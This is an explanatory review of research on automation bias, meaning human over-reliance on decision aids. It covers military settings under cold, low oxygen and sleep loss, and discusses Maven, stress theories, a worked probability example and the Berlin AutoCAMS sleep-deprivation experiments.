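# Automation bias in military decisions made under cold, low oxygen and fatigue

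## Automation bias and the conditions in which military decisions are made

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. It matters to armed forces because they now give commanders and operators many decision aids, which offer a diagnosis, a cue or a recommended action but leave the decision to a person. This arrangement works only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Military personnel often work in conditions that make this difficult, such as at a sentry post at minus 30 °C, on a ridge at 15,000 feet or on a ship's bridge at four in the morning. Few experiments have directly tested whether people rely more on machines in such conditions.

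### What counts as automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in work on airline cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios that allowed two kinds of mistake. The researchers traced both to pilots using the machine's cues as a mental short cut, a "heuristic replacement" for watching for information and thinking it through themselves.

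A commission error is following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong, and an omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (Shaw, 2026), a paper for the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, gives an example of each. In the first, an air defence officer fires on a friendly aircraft because its identification signal failed and the software labelled it hostile, although other indications suggested it was not. In the second, a surveillance operator sees an enemy patrol on a monitor but ignores it because the detection software drew no red box around it.

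Complacency, a related problem, means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, reviewed the definitions and found that most also require the insufficient checking to lead to a failure. Some researchers object that this is circular and prefer to compare how often a person looks with how often they ought to. By that measure, an operator can be complacent even when nothing goes wrong, which seems right. Shaw distinguishes complacency from automation bias by saying that the complacent operator looks away from the screen, while the biased one looks at it and believes it over everything else. That is a little too simple, because people make commission errors without consulting the raw data, after consulting and discounting it, or after looking straight at it without taking it in.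 Complacency describes where an operator's attention went during a watch, and it often contributes to automation bias, which describes how a decision came about.

Neither is the same as trust. A person can say that a system is unreliable and still do what it recommends. Merritt and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can pull attention away from an automated system even when trust in it is low. They also asked 475 people online how often each would monitor various systems in imagined busy situations. Attitudes to monitoring predicted the answers (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), while a general propensity to trust machines did not predict them significantly. Because the situations were hypothetical, the result is suggestive at best. But it supports the usual practice in this field of judging automation bias by behaviour, with the experimenter recording what the person checked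 and accepted.

Reliance means acting on a machine's advice, whether or not that is justified, and most reliance is sensible. Over-reliance, which some studies call misuse, means accepting wrong advice when an available check would have exposed the error. An officer with no time and no second source of information may therefore follow bad advice without showing any bias. The opposite of over-reliance is disuse, which means rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency behind disuse.

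An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, which concerns how people weigh what is in front of them, from another problem that is easily confused with it. If software filters the options before they reach a commander, the commander never sees the ones it dropped.

### Rested people do it too

Automation bias can occur without cold, altitude or lost sleep. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students sat at a computer for a little over an hour. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The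 students could check the aid with one glance at another part of the same screen.

The aid failed to alert students to six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who faced the same events without it. The aid also gave six directives that contradicted the instruments, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them. One participant followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

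The students thought the aid was about 81 per cent reliable, when it was in fact 94 per cent reliable, but they followed it anyway. Those who made the most errors tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. The bias is hard to train away because following the aid is nearly always right.

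In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students did a similar task, alone or in pairs. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (commission errors) and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (omission errors). Working in pairs made no difference to either figure, and neither did telling people they must verify every directive or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Only teaching people about the two errors helped. It reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation with two-pilot crews, in which the bias also persisted.

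Students pushing buttons in a cubicle face much lower stakes than officers making life-and-death decisions, so the exact rates should not be applied to officers. The baseline still matters when attributing errors to stress, because a cold or exhausted operator who follows a wrong cue may have done the same when warm and rested. Only a comparison with rested people can show whether stress made the error more likely.

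### The aids in use in 2026

Kahn and colleagues say most military decision aids are still in development, though some are now in the field. The aids that commanders and operators encounter fall roughly into four categories.

Target cueing tools search sensor feeds or databases and suggest targets. The best known is the Maven Smart System, supplied to the US military by the American company Palantir, which combines many streams of data for commanders. Israel has used two such tools in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel produces target lists with colour-coded estimates of collateral damage, according to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* Threat classification tools label a radar track or a figure on camera as friendly, hostile or unknown, and air defence depends heavily on them. Course-of-action tools propose how to route a force, where to send supplies or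 whom to evacuate first. Intelligence tools combine and summarise reports and imagery. Ukraine's Delta, which lets staff query battlefield sensor data, is mostly an intelligence tool, as are the language models that analysts use to digest text.

The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth came during the war with Iran, in which another official said the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand, some of whom would have been in a position to spot a mistake.

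Aids also differ in their degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does. When an aircraft approaches, the least automated software only highlights its track. More automated software labels the track hostile, and at the next level it also recommends an interceptor but needs permission to fire. The most automated software fires unless somebody stops it. Shaw notes that crews of the Russian-built S-400, which India operates, may have to run it in semi-automatic or fully automatic mode because they have only seconds to react. The operator's remaining task is then to recognize when the machine is wrong in time to prevent a mistaken launch.

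### Where people use them, and in what state

The Maven user counts do not separate staff in heated headquarters from people in the field, but use of the system is moving toward the field. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard plans to adopt it too. The Pentagon also wants computing power in containers close to the fighting.

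Some of that fighting would be in the cold. *With the cold breed* (Simkins, 2026) covers the US Army's 11th Airborne Division, which trains for war in Alaska. Fisher (2025), an Army engineer, writes that extreme cold there and in similar places drains the strongest soldiers and their equipment. Cold stress is the strain on a body that is losing heat faster than it comfortably can. Researchers describe it using ambient temperature, which is that of the surrounding air or water, and core temperature, which is that of the deep organs. Core temperature is normally about 37 °C, and hypothermia begins when it falls below 35 °C. An uncomfortable sentry with numb hands may still have a normal core temperature, so an experiment on cold skin and discomfort does not establish what happens to a person whose core has cooled.

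Soldiers at mountain posts can also develop hypoxia, in which too little oxygen reaches the body's tissues. Air at altitude contains the same proportion of oxygen as air at sea level, but the pressure is lower, so each breath delivers less. At 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), a height Shaw gives for Indian positions in Ladakh and on the Siachen glacier, the pressure is a little over half its sea-level value. Oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, measures how this exposure affects a person. It is normally 95 per cent or more at sea level and commonly falls into the 80s at such heights. The same altitude can affect people quite differently, because soldiers who have spent weeks on a mountain partly adapt, while aircrew whose cabin loses pressure have no chance to.

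Sleep loss is the most widespread of these conditions and is usually measured in hours awake since the last sleep. A person who misses one night has typically been awake for about 24 hours by the next morning, but someone who sleeps four or five hours a night for a week builds up a sleep debt that this measure doesn't capture. Time of day has a separate effect. The body clock makes people least alert in the hours before dawn, called the circadian low, and a ship's night watch includes those hours. Time-on-task fatigue is the decline in performance that comes from staying on one task without a break. Experimenters measure it in minutes or hours of continuous work, and even a well-slept radar operator can show it within the first half-hour.

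In the field, conditions such as low oxygen and fatigue occur together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a US Ranger platoon that had gone in by night and was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight on a high Afghan ridgeline in 2009. The platoon faced altitude, lost sleep, long exertion and acute stress, which is the body's response to immediate threat or pressure. Laboratory researchers mostly study one of these conditions at a time.

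### The claim that stressed commanders will defer

The strong claim is that a sufficiently stressed commander will almost inevitably defer to the machine. Shaw comes closest to stating it outright, calling automation bias "a physiological inevitability in high-altitude warfare". The argument is that doubting a machine takes slow, deliberate thought, because the doubter has to find and weigh other evidence. Such thought depends on the prefrontal cortex, which works less well when short of oxygen, and extreme cold impairs thinking further. The aid, by contrast, offers a clear answer that takes no effort to accept. The conclusion is that a freezing, hypoxic officer cannot stay sceptical and accepts the answer on the screen. Shaw also expects reliance to rise linearly with stress.

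Every step of this is plausible, but the last is an inference. The evidence Shaw cites concerns attention, vigilance and reasoning at altitude and in the cold, and does not measure how often hypoxic or cold people accept wrong advice from a machine. Shaw's recommendations are also hard to reconcile with the word "inevitability". They include training officers to recognize when a system is giving false information, and aids that slow down and explain their output when sensors show that the operator is under strain. Neither would help much if deference were unavoidable.

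Other sources reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe automation bias as "habituated compliance" that operates in every decision cycle. They attribute it to habit and lost practice, which would affect a comfortable commander as much as a cold one. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that people in high-stakes settings may shift responsibility onto the system without realising it. That fits Skitka's finding about students who felt the aid had taken over their job, though her students were not under great stress.

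Weaker versions of this claim are more common. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET at Georgetown University, tells users to understand how a decision aid may play on their biases, "especially in stressful scenarios". Mackiewicz's *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (2026) argues that stress, uncertainty and pressure from the organisation make decisions with AI less reliable when time is short. Neither specifies whether people under stress trust AI too much or too little, as when an officer distrusts a correct warning.

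The strong claim is more useful to test because evidence could count against it. It predicts that stressed people check less than rested people, that they accept more wrong advice as a result, and that few of them resist this effect. A fair test needs an aid that is sometimes wrong, a check that the person could make, and a rested group doing the same task. Showing that tired or hypoxic people think more slowly would not be enough, since they may still check the aid's advice.

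## Why stress could raise or lower reliance on a machine

Psychologists have two well-developed accounts of how stress affects people at work, and they lead to opposite predictions about decision aids. One supports Shaw's view that people under stress accept a machine's advice more readily. According to the other, people who feel impaired put extra effort into whatever matters most, and may check the machine more closely than usual. Researchers developed both to explain stress in general, and each needs an extra assumption to yield a prediction about machines.

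### Weaker control and quicker acceptance

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, set out the case that stress increases reliance. They argue that stress impairs the prefrontal cortex and pushes people towards intuitive judgement, much as Shaw argues low oxygen does. They add that judging an aid takes working memory, the small amount of information someone can keep in mind and use at once, because people have to recall how reliable the aid has been and weigh that against the evidence in the current case. They also have to notice afterwards whether the aid was right.

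McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to raise reliance in this way without changing trust, but in their experiment stress did not significantly change overall reliance. They also describe a slower effect, in which stressed people fail to learn from feedback and keep relying on an aid that is worse than they expected.

The biological evidence comes largely from animals. According to *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, a 2019 review, even mild stress raises dopamine and noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex if the animal cannot control the stressor. At high levels, these chemicals set off reactions that quieten nerve cells, and monkeys' prefrontal cells fire less during working-memory tasks. A stressor the animal can control does not trigger the dopamine release. *Mechanistic insights into combined prefrontal tDCS and vagal nerve stimulation* (2026) describes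 how the amygdala, a region that reacts to threat, also strengthens reflexive and habitual behaviour under stress. If people respond as the animals do, a sentry who can do nothing about the cold may think less clearly than a patrol leader who can move everyone off the ridge.

The evidence from people is mixed. McGuire and Bernkopf cite an experiment by Margittai and colleagues in which people who took hydrocortisone, a form of the stress hormone cortisol, did worse on the cognitive reflection test. Each question in that test has an intuitive but wrong answer, which is much like a wrong recommendation that an aid presents as certain. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) reports brain scans taken during about five minutes of stressful mental arithmetic and then during choices between risky and safe options. Part of the prefrontal cortex became more active during the arithmetic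 but not during the choices. The researchers took this as support for the "stress-induced deliberation-to-intuition" model, although arithmetic may use the region more than choosing does.

Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, found no shift toward intuitive decisions under stress. They told participants to expect electric shocks at unpredictable moments and measured two biases. One was the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss (83 participants). The other was the preference for smaller rewards sooner over larger ones later (36 participants). Participants felt stressed and showed both biases, but stress did not change either. If stress generally made people more intuitive, both biases should have grown.

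Even if stress makes people respond more intuitively, the intuitive response to an aid isn't always to accept its advice. An operator who has followed a hundred correct cues will probably follow the next one, but an officer whose aid has raised false alarms all week is used to ignoring it, and stress might make that officer dismiss a correct warning. Research on stress and morality has also found effects in both directions, with stressed people behaving worse in some studies and better in others. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* (2023) links the effect to each person's moral default. If the same pattern applies to machines, stress would strengthen whatever habit a person already has with the aid, which could mean over-reliance or disuse.

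### Extra effort on the main task

The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model (1997) explains why people under stress often perform better than expected. Flood and Keegan (2022), in *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, describe its two levels of control. An automatic level, which takes little effort, handles familiar work in easy conditions. When an internal "effort monitor" detects that demands exceed what this level can handle, a supervisory level takes over. The person may then work harder, which protects the main task for a while, or aim for a lower standard.

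Earle, Hockey and colleagues add in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation* (2015) that people work within an effort budget. They put in more effort as they experience greater demands, until they reach the budget's limit. Those who still value the goal may then raise the limit, while others keep it the same or lower it.

Hockey (1998), in *Effects of Sleep-Deprivation and User-Interface on Complex Performance*, tested the prediction that people under stress maintain their performance by working harder and becoming more selective. Secondary tasks suffer as a result, and Flood and Keegan suggest that mood and teamwork may too. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024) adds bodily comfort to the list. An exhausted air defence operator who followed this pattern would still examine each track before accepting its label, but would answer the radio late and fall behind on the log. That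 operator would accept no more wrong advice than a rested one, and perhaps less.

This outcome requires the operator to treat checking as part of the main task. If the operator sees the job as clearing a queue of alerts, checking becomes a secondary task and will decline as other secondary tasks do. Flood and Keegan list mental short cuts in secondary tasks among the hidden drawbacks of compensation, and Mosier and Skitka originally described automation bias as this kind of short cut. The compensatory model can therefore predict either more or less automation bias.

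Verification is an easy standard to lower, because superiors usually see the decision and not the checking behind it. Flood and Keegan doubt that soldiers in combat can lower their standards, since their targets are often fixed and imposed from outside, but a tired officer can meet every deadline while verifying less and less.

Evidence from military training suggests that people can compensate for stress within limits. Flood and Keegan describe studies of a US survival course in which instructors put trainees through a mock prisoner-of-war interrogation. In one study, only simple reaction time got worse, while performance on more complex tasks stayed the same or improved. In others, attention, memory and reasoning also suffered.

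Compensating through extra effort may also make people less careful later. Earle and colleagues had 28 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system for 100 minutes at a time, taking over by hand when one, three or five of its automatic controllers failed. The researchers told some participants that vital experiments on board depended on very stable conditions and urged them to make every effort. These participants worked harder, and their fatigue rose more steeply with the workload. Afterwards, when looking for faults in a network of 30 nodes, they used more low-effort strategies that were closer to guessing than to working out where the fault must be. An officer who checks every cue carefully through a long attack may be more inclined to take shortcuts on the next task.

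Hockey's later work distinguishes three modes of working: engaged, strain and disengaged. *Work management under stress* turns the theory into a computer simulation that reproduces all three. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it does not show that people behave this way. If they do, the same person could check an aid more than usual early in a hard night and hardly at all by the end, and a one-hour experiment would miss the change.

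### Where the remaining attention goes

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people take attention away from the one that seems to be running well without them. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes easier. When the aid fails, their attention is elsewhere, even if they are looking at the data.

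On this account, the number of competing tasks matters as much as the amount of attention that stress removes. A tired radar operator with one screen and a quiet radio can drop minor chores and use the remaining attention to check the machine's output. A platoon leader under fire, with casualties, a map and two radio nets to manage, has more urgent things to attend to. The same loss of sleep could therefore make the radar operator more careful and the platoon leader less careful.

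Stress can also change what a person pays attention to. Flood and Keegan describe attentional control theory, the theory that anxiety draws attention away from a person's goals and towards whatever stands out. According to the theory, anxiety particularly disrupts the ability to hold back a response and to switch between tasks. Questioning an alert takes both, since the operator has to refrain from acting on it and turn to the sensor data instead.

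### Noticing the impairment

People can compensate for stress only if they notice that something is wrong. Earle and colleagues explain that people decide how much effort to make based on their own estimate of what the task demands, so officers who feel sharper than they are have no reason to try harder. Other things being equal, the model therefore predicts more compensation for stressors that people can feel, such as sleepiness or numb hands, than for low oxygen, which can dull a person's judgement before they notice it. Even people who know they are sleepy often misjudge how much worse they are performing.

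An officer who notices that they are not at their best might check the aid more carefully, as Hockey's model suggests, or might equally decide that the machine is now the better judge and follow it more often. The second response looks like automation bias, but it can be sensible.

### When a tired person should defer more

Suppose that an operator and an aid each label radar tracks as hostile or friendly. The aid is right with probability r and the operator with probability h. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other any more likely. With only two labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The aid is right and the operator wrong with probability r(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − r). When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is therefore:

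r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time (r = 0.90) and a rested operator is right 85 per cent of the time (h = 0.85), they will disagree on about 220 of every 1,000 tracks. The aid will be right on 135 of these, a probability of 0.61. If exhaustion reduces the operator's accuracy to 70 per cent (h = 0.70), they will disagree on 340 tracks, and the aid will be right on 270 of these, a probability of 0.79.

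The tired operator should therefore defer more. The odds in favour of the aid have risen from about 1.6 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, so a further clue that would once have justified overruling it may no longer be enough. An experimenter who counted only how often the operator deferred would see reliance rise and might mistake justified deference for bias. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer, which is the situation the formula describes. But they gave each person two AI partners, one 90 per cent reliable and one 60 per cent, so they could also see whether people relied more on the better one.

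The formula gives the best choice for an operator who has only the two opinions. An operator who can call up the raw radar data in five seconds can do better by checking it. The aid is wrong in 70 of its 340 disagreements with the tired operator, and a good check would expose those errors. Accepting all 340 recommendations unchecked would be over-reliance in those 70 cases, even though the odds favored the aid.

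The operator's errors and the aid's are often not independent. If both work from the same blurred image, they will tend to misjudge the same tracks. With independent errors, the tired operator and the aid are both wrong on 30 tracks in 1,000. If shared data raises this to 80, they disagree on only 240 tracks, and the aid is right on 92 per cent of those, so the case for deferring is even stronger. However, the 80 shared mistakes are among the 760 tracks on which they agree, where the operator has no reason to look again. Seeing the aid's advice first can also make errors overlap, because it shapes the operator's own impression. McGuire and Bernkopf avoided this by having people choose an answer before the AI gave its own.

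An aid may also get worse in the same conditions that wear down its user. Snow and haze can block a camera's view while the cold exhausts the person watching its feed. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60 per cent and the operator's to 70 per cent, the aid is right in only 39 per cent of disagreements, and the operator should usually overrule it. An operator who has heard only the advertised figure of 90 per cent would usually defer to the aid instead.

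A single accuracy figure can mislead even in good weather if one label is rare. Suppose one track in ten is hostile, and the aid and the rested operator are each as accurate on hostile tracks as on friendly ones. The aid is still right in 61 per cent of all disagreements. But when it labels a track hostile and the operator thinks the track is friendly, the aid is right only 15 per cent of the time.

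### Measurements that separate the predictions

Four measurements together can distinguish a stressed person who has stopped questioning the aid from one who is compensating or deferring to it for good reason.

| What the person is doing | Share of data checked | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice without much thought | Falls | More | Less | Stays high, even on wrong answers |
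| Compensating with extra effort | Holds or rises | Same or less | About the same | May fall |
| Deferring with good reason | Holds where a check is available | More only where no check is available | Less | Falls in line with accuracy |

Experimenters can measure the share of relevant data a participant checks by hiding each reading until the participant opens it. This is the most direct record of verification, but a tired person can open every reading and take in nothing, so experimenters also need to count how often participants accept wrong advice. That count is hard to collect in large numbers because people become wary once they have caught an aid in a mistake. The cleanest test is the first automation failure, when a previously reliable aid first gives wrong advice. Each participant can provide only one such result, so small experiments give rough estimates.

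An experimenter who records only how often people accept wrong advice can't tell whether stress has made them more willing to follow the aid or less able to tell right advice from wrong. Recording how often they accept right advice helps separate the two. Suppose rested people accept 40 per cent of wrong advice and 80 per cent of right advice. If stressed people accept 60 per cent of wrong advice and about 90 per cent of right advice, they are following the aid more readily but can still tell the difference about as well. If they accept 60 per cent of both, they can't tell the difference at all.

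Flood and Keegan recommend measuring effort as well as performance, since a person who is barely coping can perform as well as one who is fine. A rise in reported effort, together with slower responses on secondary tasks, would suggest that the person is working harder to maintain performance.

People use their confidence to decide when to overrule the machine. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In the worked example, the tired operator is right in 70 of the 340 disagreements. An operator who still feels surer on those 70 tracks can keep their own answer on many of them and defer to the machine on most of the rest. One who feels equally unsure about all 340 may defer just as often, but can't tell which tracks to overrule the machine on.

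## Sleep loss and the checking of automated diagnoses

An experiment in Berlin came close to a fair test of the strong claim about sleep loss. People who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked the aid more thoroughly than they did when rested, and fewer of them followed it when it was wrong. Shaw's argument predicts the opposite. But the finding on wrong advice comes from 32 people who each faced a single wrong diagnosis, and related experiments support only part of the Berlin results.

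### A life-support system that breaks down

Much of this evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the version used at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Five subsystems keep the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. A master alarm then lights up, and the operator has to diagnose the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the alarm stays red.

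An aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis when the alarm lights up. In the least automated version, the operator does everything else. The most automated version also carries out the repair and the manual control once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

Operators can test a diagnosis because each fault produces its own pattern of tank levels, flow rates and trends. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to check the diagnosis, but for the hardest the operator must also try a control and watch the effect. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. Operators also have two minor jobs, logging the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute.

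Rested people often accept wrong diagnoses from AFIRA. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, 18 of 42 students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so the fault's difficulty does not explain the errors.

### More than 20 hours awake

The same three researchers used AutoCAMS to study sleep loss in an experiment published in 2011. Each of 32 engineering students did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart and in either order. They got up at 8 a.m. on the day of the experiment, so by the start of the night session they had been awake for 20 hours and were at the circadian low. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the one that also repaired them. Each session had five 40-minute blocks of six faults, and the aid was available in the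 middle three blocks.

AFIRA gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before its first wrong one, near the end of the second. Sixteen students encountered this failure during the day and 16 at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Simple reaction time | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
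| Share of necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students also opened a larger share of the readings, which is better evidence of verification than the extra three seconds they took before ordering a repair, since the delay could simply reflect slowness from fatigue. Among the students who encountered the failure during the day, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on. They opened an average of 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings for the critical fault, while the nine who caught the mistake opened all of them. At night, checking stayed high throughout. The degree of automation made no difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis.

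The researchers found this surprising and offered two explanations. Tired students may have known they were more likely to make mistakes and guarded against them. Or they may have clicked through the readings partly to stay awake, in which case the effect might disappear in a busy control room, where the work keeps people alert.

The extra care took effort and slowed the students' responses to the communication link. By day, the aid freed them to answer it faster, in about 1.9 seconds compared with 2.0 without the aid. At night, their responses grew slower as the session went on, even while the aid was working. They also rated their effort higher than by day, although they logged carbon dioxide about as reliably. The compensatory control model predicts roughly this pattern for people who treat checking as part of the main task.

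### How far to trust the result

The researchers tested the difference between 7 of 16 and 1 of 16 with an analysis of variance, which gave a p-value below 0.02. Fisher's exact test suits such small counts better. It gives a two-sided probability of about 0.04 that chance alone would divide eight errors between two groups of 16 at least this unevenly. One more error at night would have raised this to 0.11, and one fewer by day to 0.08. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 to 61 percentage points. The data therefore support a reduction in errors but leave its size very uncertain.

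The daytime rate of 7 in 16 is also uncertain. It is close to the 18 of 42 in the later experiment with rested students, but in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, only 9 of 44 rested students followed the first wrong diagnosis. If the true rate is that low, a group of 16 would produce one error or none about 13 per cent of the time, even if sleep loss had no effect.

Another problem with the design is that every student who met the failure at night had first used the aid by day, and vice versa. The low error rate might therefore partly reflect how the students first got to know the aid, as well as how tired they were when it failed. The results on checking are more reliable because each student provided data in both states, over 18 aided faults per session.

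Several features of the experiment also made checking easy. The students had a four-hour training session and then passed a 45-minute test. The experimenters told them that the aid was good but not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. A new fault came about every seven minutes, each reading took one click, and the only other work was the two minor jobs. An air defence officer with seconds to decide, or an analyst with a long queue of alerts, has much less chance to check. Some military operators are also tired before they start, as in undersea threat detection, the task in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, where they first gather the data at sea.

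The effect of sleep loss also depends on the kind of task. According to the review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), short-term sleep loss leaves performance on complex rule-based tasks largely unharmed, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. It still impairs decisions that involve the unexpected, revising a plan or ignoring distractions. Checking an AFIRA diagnosis is mostly a rule-based task, since a trained operator knows which readings each fault should produce. A Washington State University laboratory study, reported by Ferguson in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, also found that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. A commander who has to abandon a plan because the machine's picture of the battlefield is wrong faces the kind of decision that sleep loss impairs.

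### Five in the morning without a sleepless night

The Berlin night session combined long waking with the circadian low, so either could have caused the extra checking. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues (2015) tried to isolate the effect of time of day by having 49 people do the AutoCAMS task at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. AFIRA was right in the first two blocks, gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong instructions in the third, and was unavailable in the fourth.

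The early-morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, including just before the aid failed. They also took more diagnostic steps when the aid gave wrong advice than they had when its advice was right, but the afternoon group did not. This resembles the Berlin result. The difference in diagnostic steps is uncertain, however, because a direct test of whether the two groups changed differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

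The extra checking did not produce better diagnoses. Diagnostic accuracy was 0.89 when the aid was right, 0.17 when it was wrong and 0.66 when there was no aid. It did not differ reliably between morning and afternoon at any stage. The faulty subsystem spent about the same amount of time outside its safe range in both groups.

The figure of 0.17 is the number of correct repairs divided by all the repairs people ordered, not the share of people who got the answer right. The score could be about 0.17 if one person in six chose the right repair immediately and nobody else ever found it, or if everyone found it on their sixth attempt. Clegg and colleagues do not report how many people accepted AFIRA's wrong diagnosis, so their experiment cannot confirm or refute the Berlin count of 7 against 1. The experiment replicated the finding that people check more at night, but not the finding that they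 make fewer errors.

### Why more checking need not catch more errors

Manzey and colleagues found that people often miss a wrong diagnosis even after opening the readings that would expose it. In their first experiment, 11 of the 18 rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if they had stopped to think, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

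In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected AFIRA's wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven of 88 students had accepted it. Six of those had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

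Sleep loss could therefore increase checking while reducing understanding. In an invented example, a rested operator opens all the necessary readings for 80 of 100 wrong diagnoses and recognises that they contradict the diagnosis in 60 per cent of those cases, catching 48 mistakes. A tired operator opens them for 95 but recognises the contradiction in only 45 per cent, catching about 43.

In Berlin, students' understanding seems to have held up at night, since 15 of 16 rejected the wrong diagnosis. Training may explain why Clegg and colleagues' early risers gained so little from their additional checks. They had learned AutoCAMS from a slide presentation in 30 to 40 minutes and practised for five minutes, whereas the Berlin students had four hours of training. Someone who is not sure what a leaking valve looks like can open all the right graphs and still not recognise the fault. Lack of skill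 is probably not the only reason, because the same people scored 0.66 on the next fault, when they had no advice to mislead them. However, that was a different fault, and by then they had already seen the aid fail.

### Earlier studies that found less checking

Research before the Berlin experiment gave good reason to expect sleep-deprived people to check automated diagnoses less. In experiments with similar life-support simulations, Hockey, Sauer and their colleagues had found that sleep-deprived people gathered information in less demanding ways.

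Sauer's *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (1997) describes one of these experiments, apparently the one that Hockey published in 1998. Sixteen people, mostly postgraduate students, each did four two-hour sessions. Two followed normal sleep, and two followed a supervised night awake with films, games and jigsaws, with the session starting at 9 a.m. Participants controlled the cabin's atmosphere about as well after the sleepless nights, when conditions were outside the target range 13.2 per cent of the time, as after normal sleep, when the figure was 12.5 per cent. But after the sleepless nights they reported more effort and looked at the cabin readings less often.

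The sleep-deprived participants also intervened slightly more, and all of the increase came from switching things on or off. This takes less thought than adjusting a setting, which requires predicting how the system will respond. Sauer suggests that they had adopted a riskier strategy of waiting for alarms instead of looking for problems. If so, sleep loss had made them more vulnerable to omission errors.

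These participants had no diagnostic aid, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed wrong advice. It measured how often they looked at the system while controlling it, both in quiet periods and during faults. The Berlin researchers measured checking only after an alarm had sounded and the aid had named a fault. A tired person might easily look at the system less overall but check a diagnosis more after an alarm, because the alarm gives them a definite task with a clear end.

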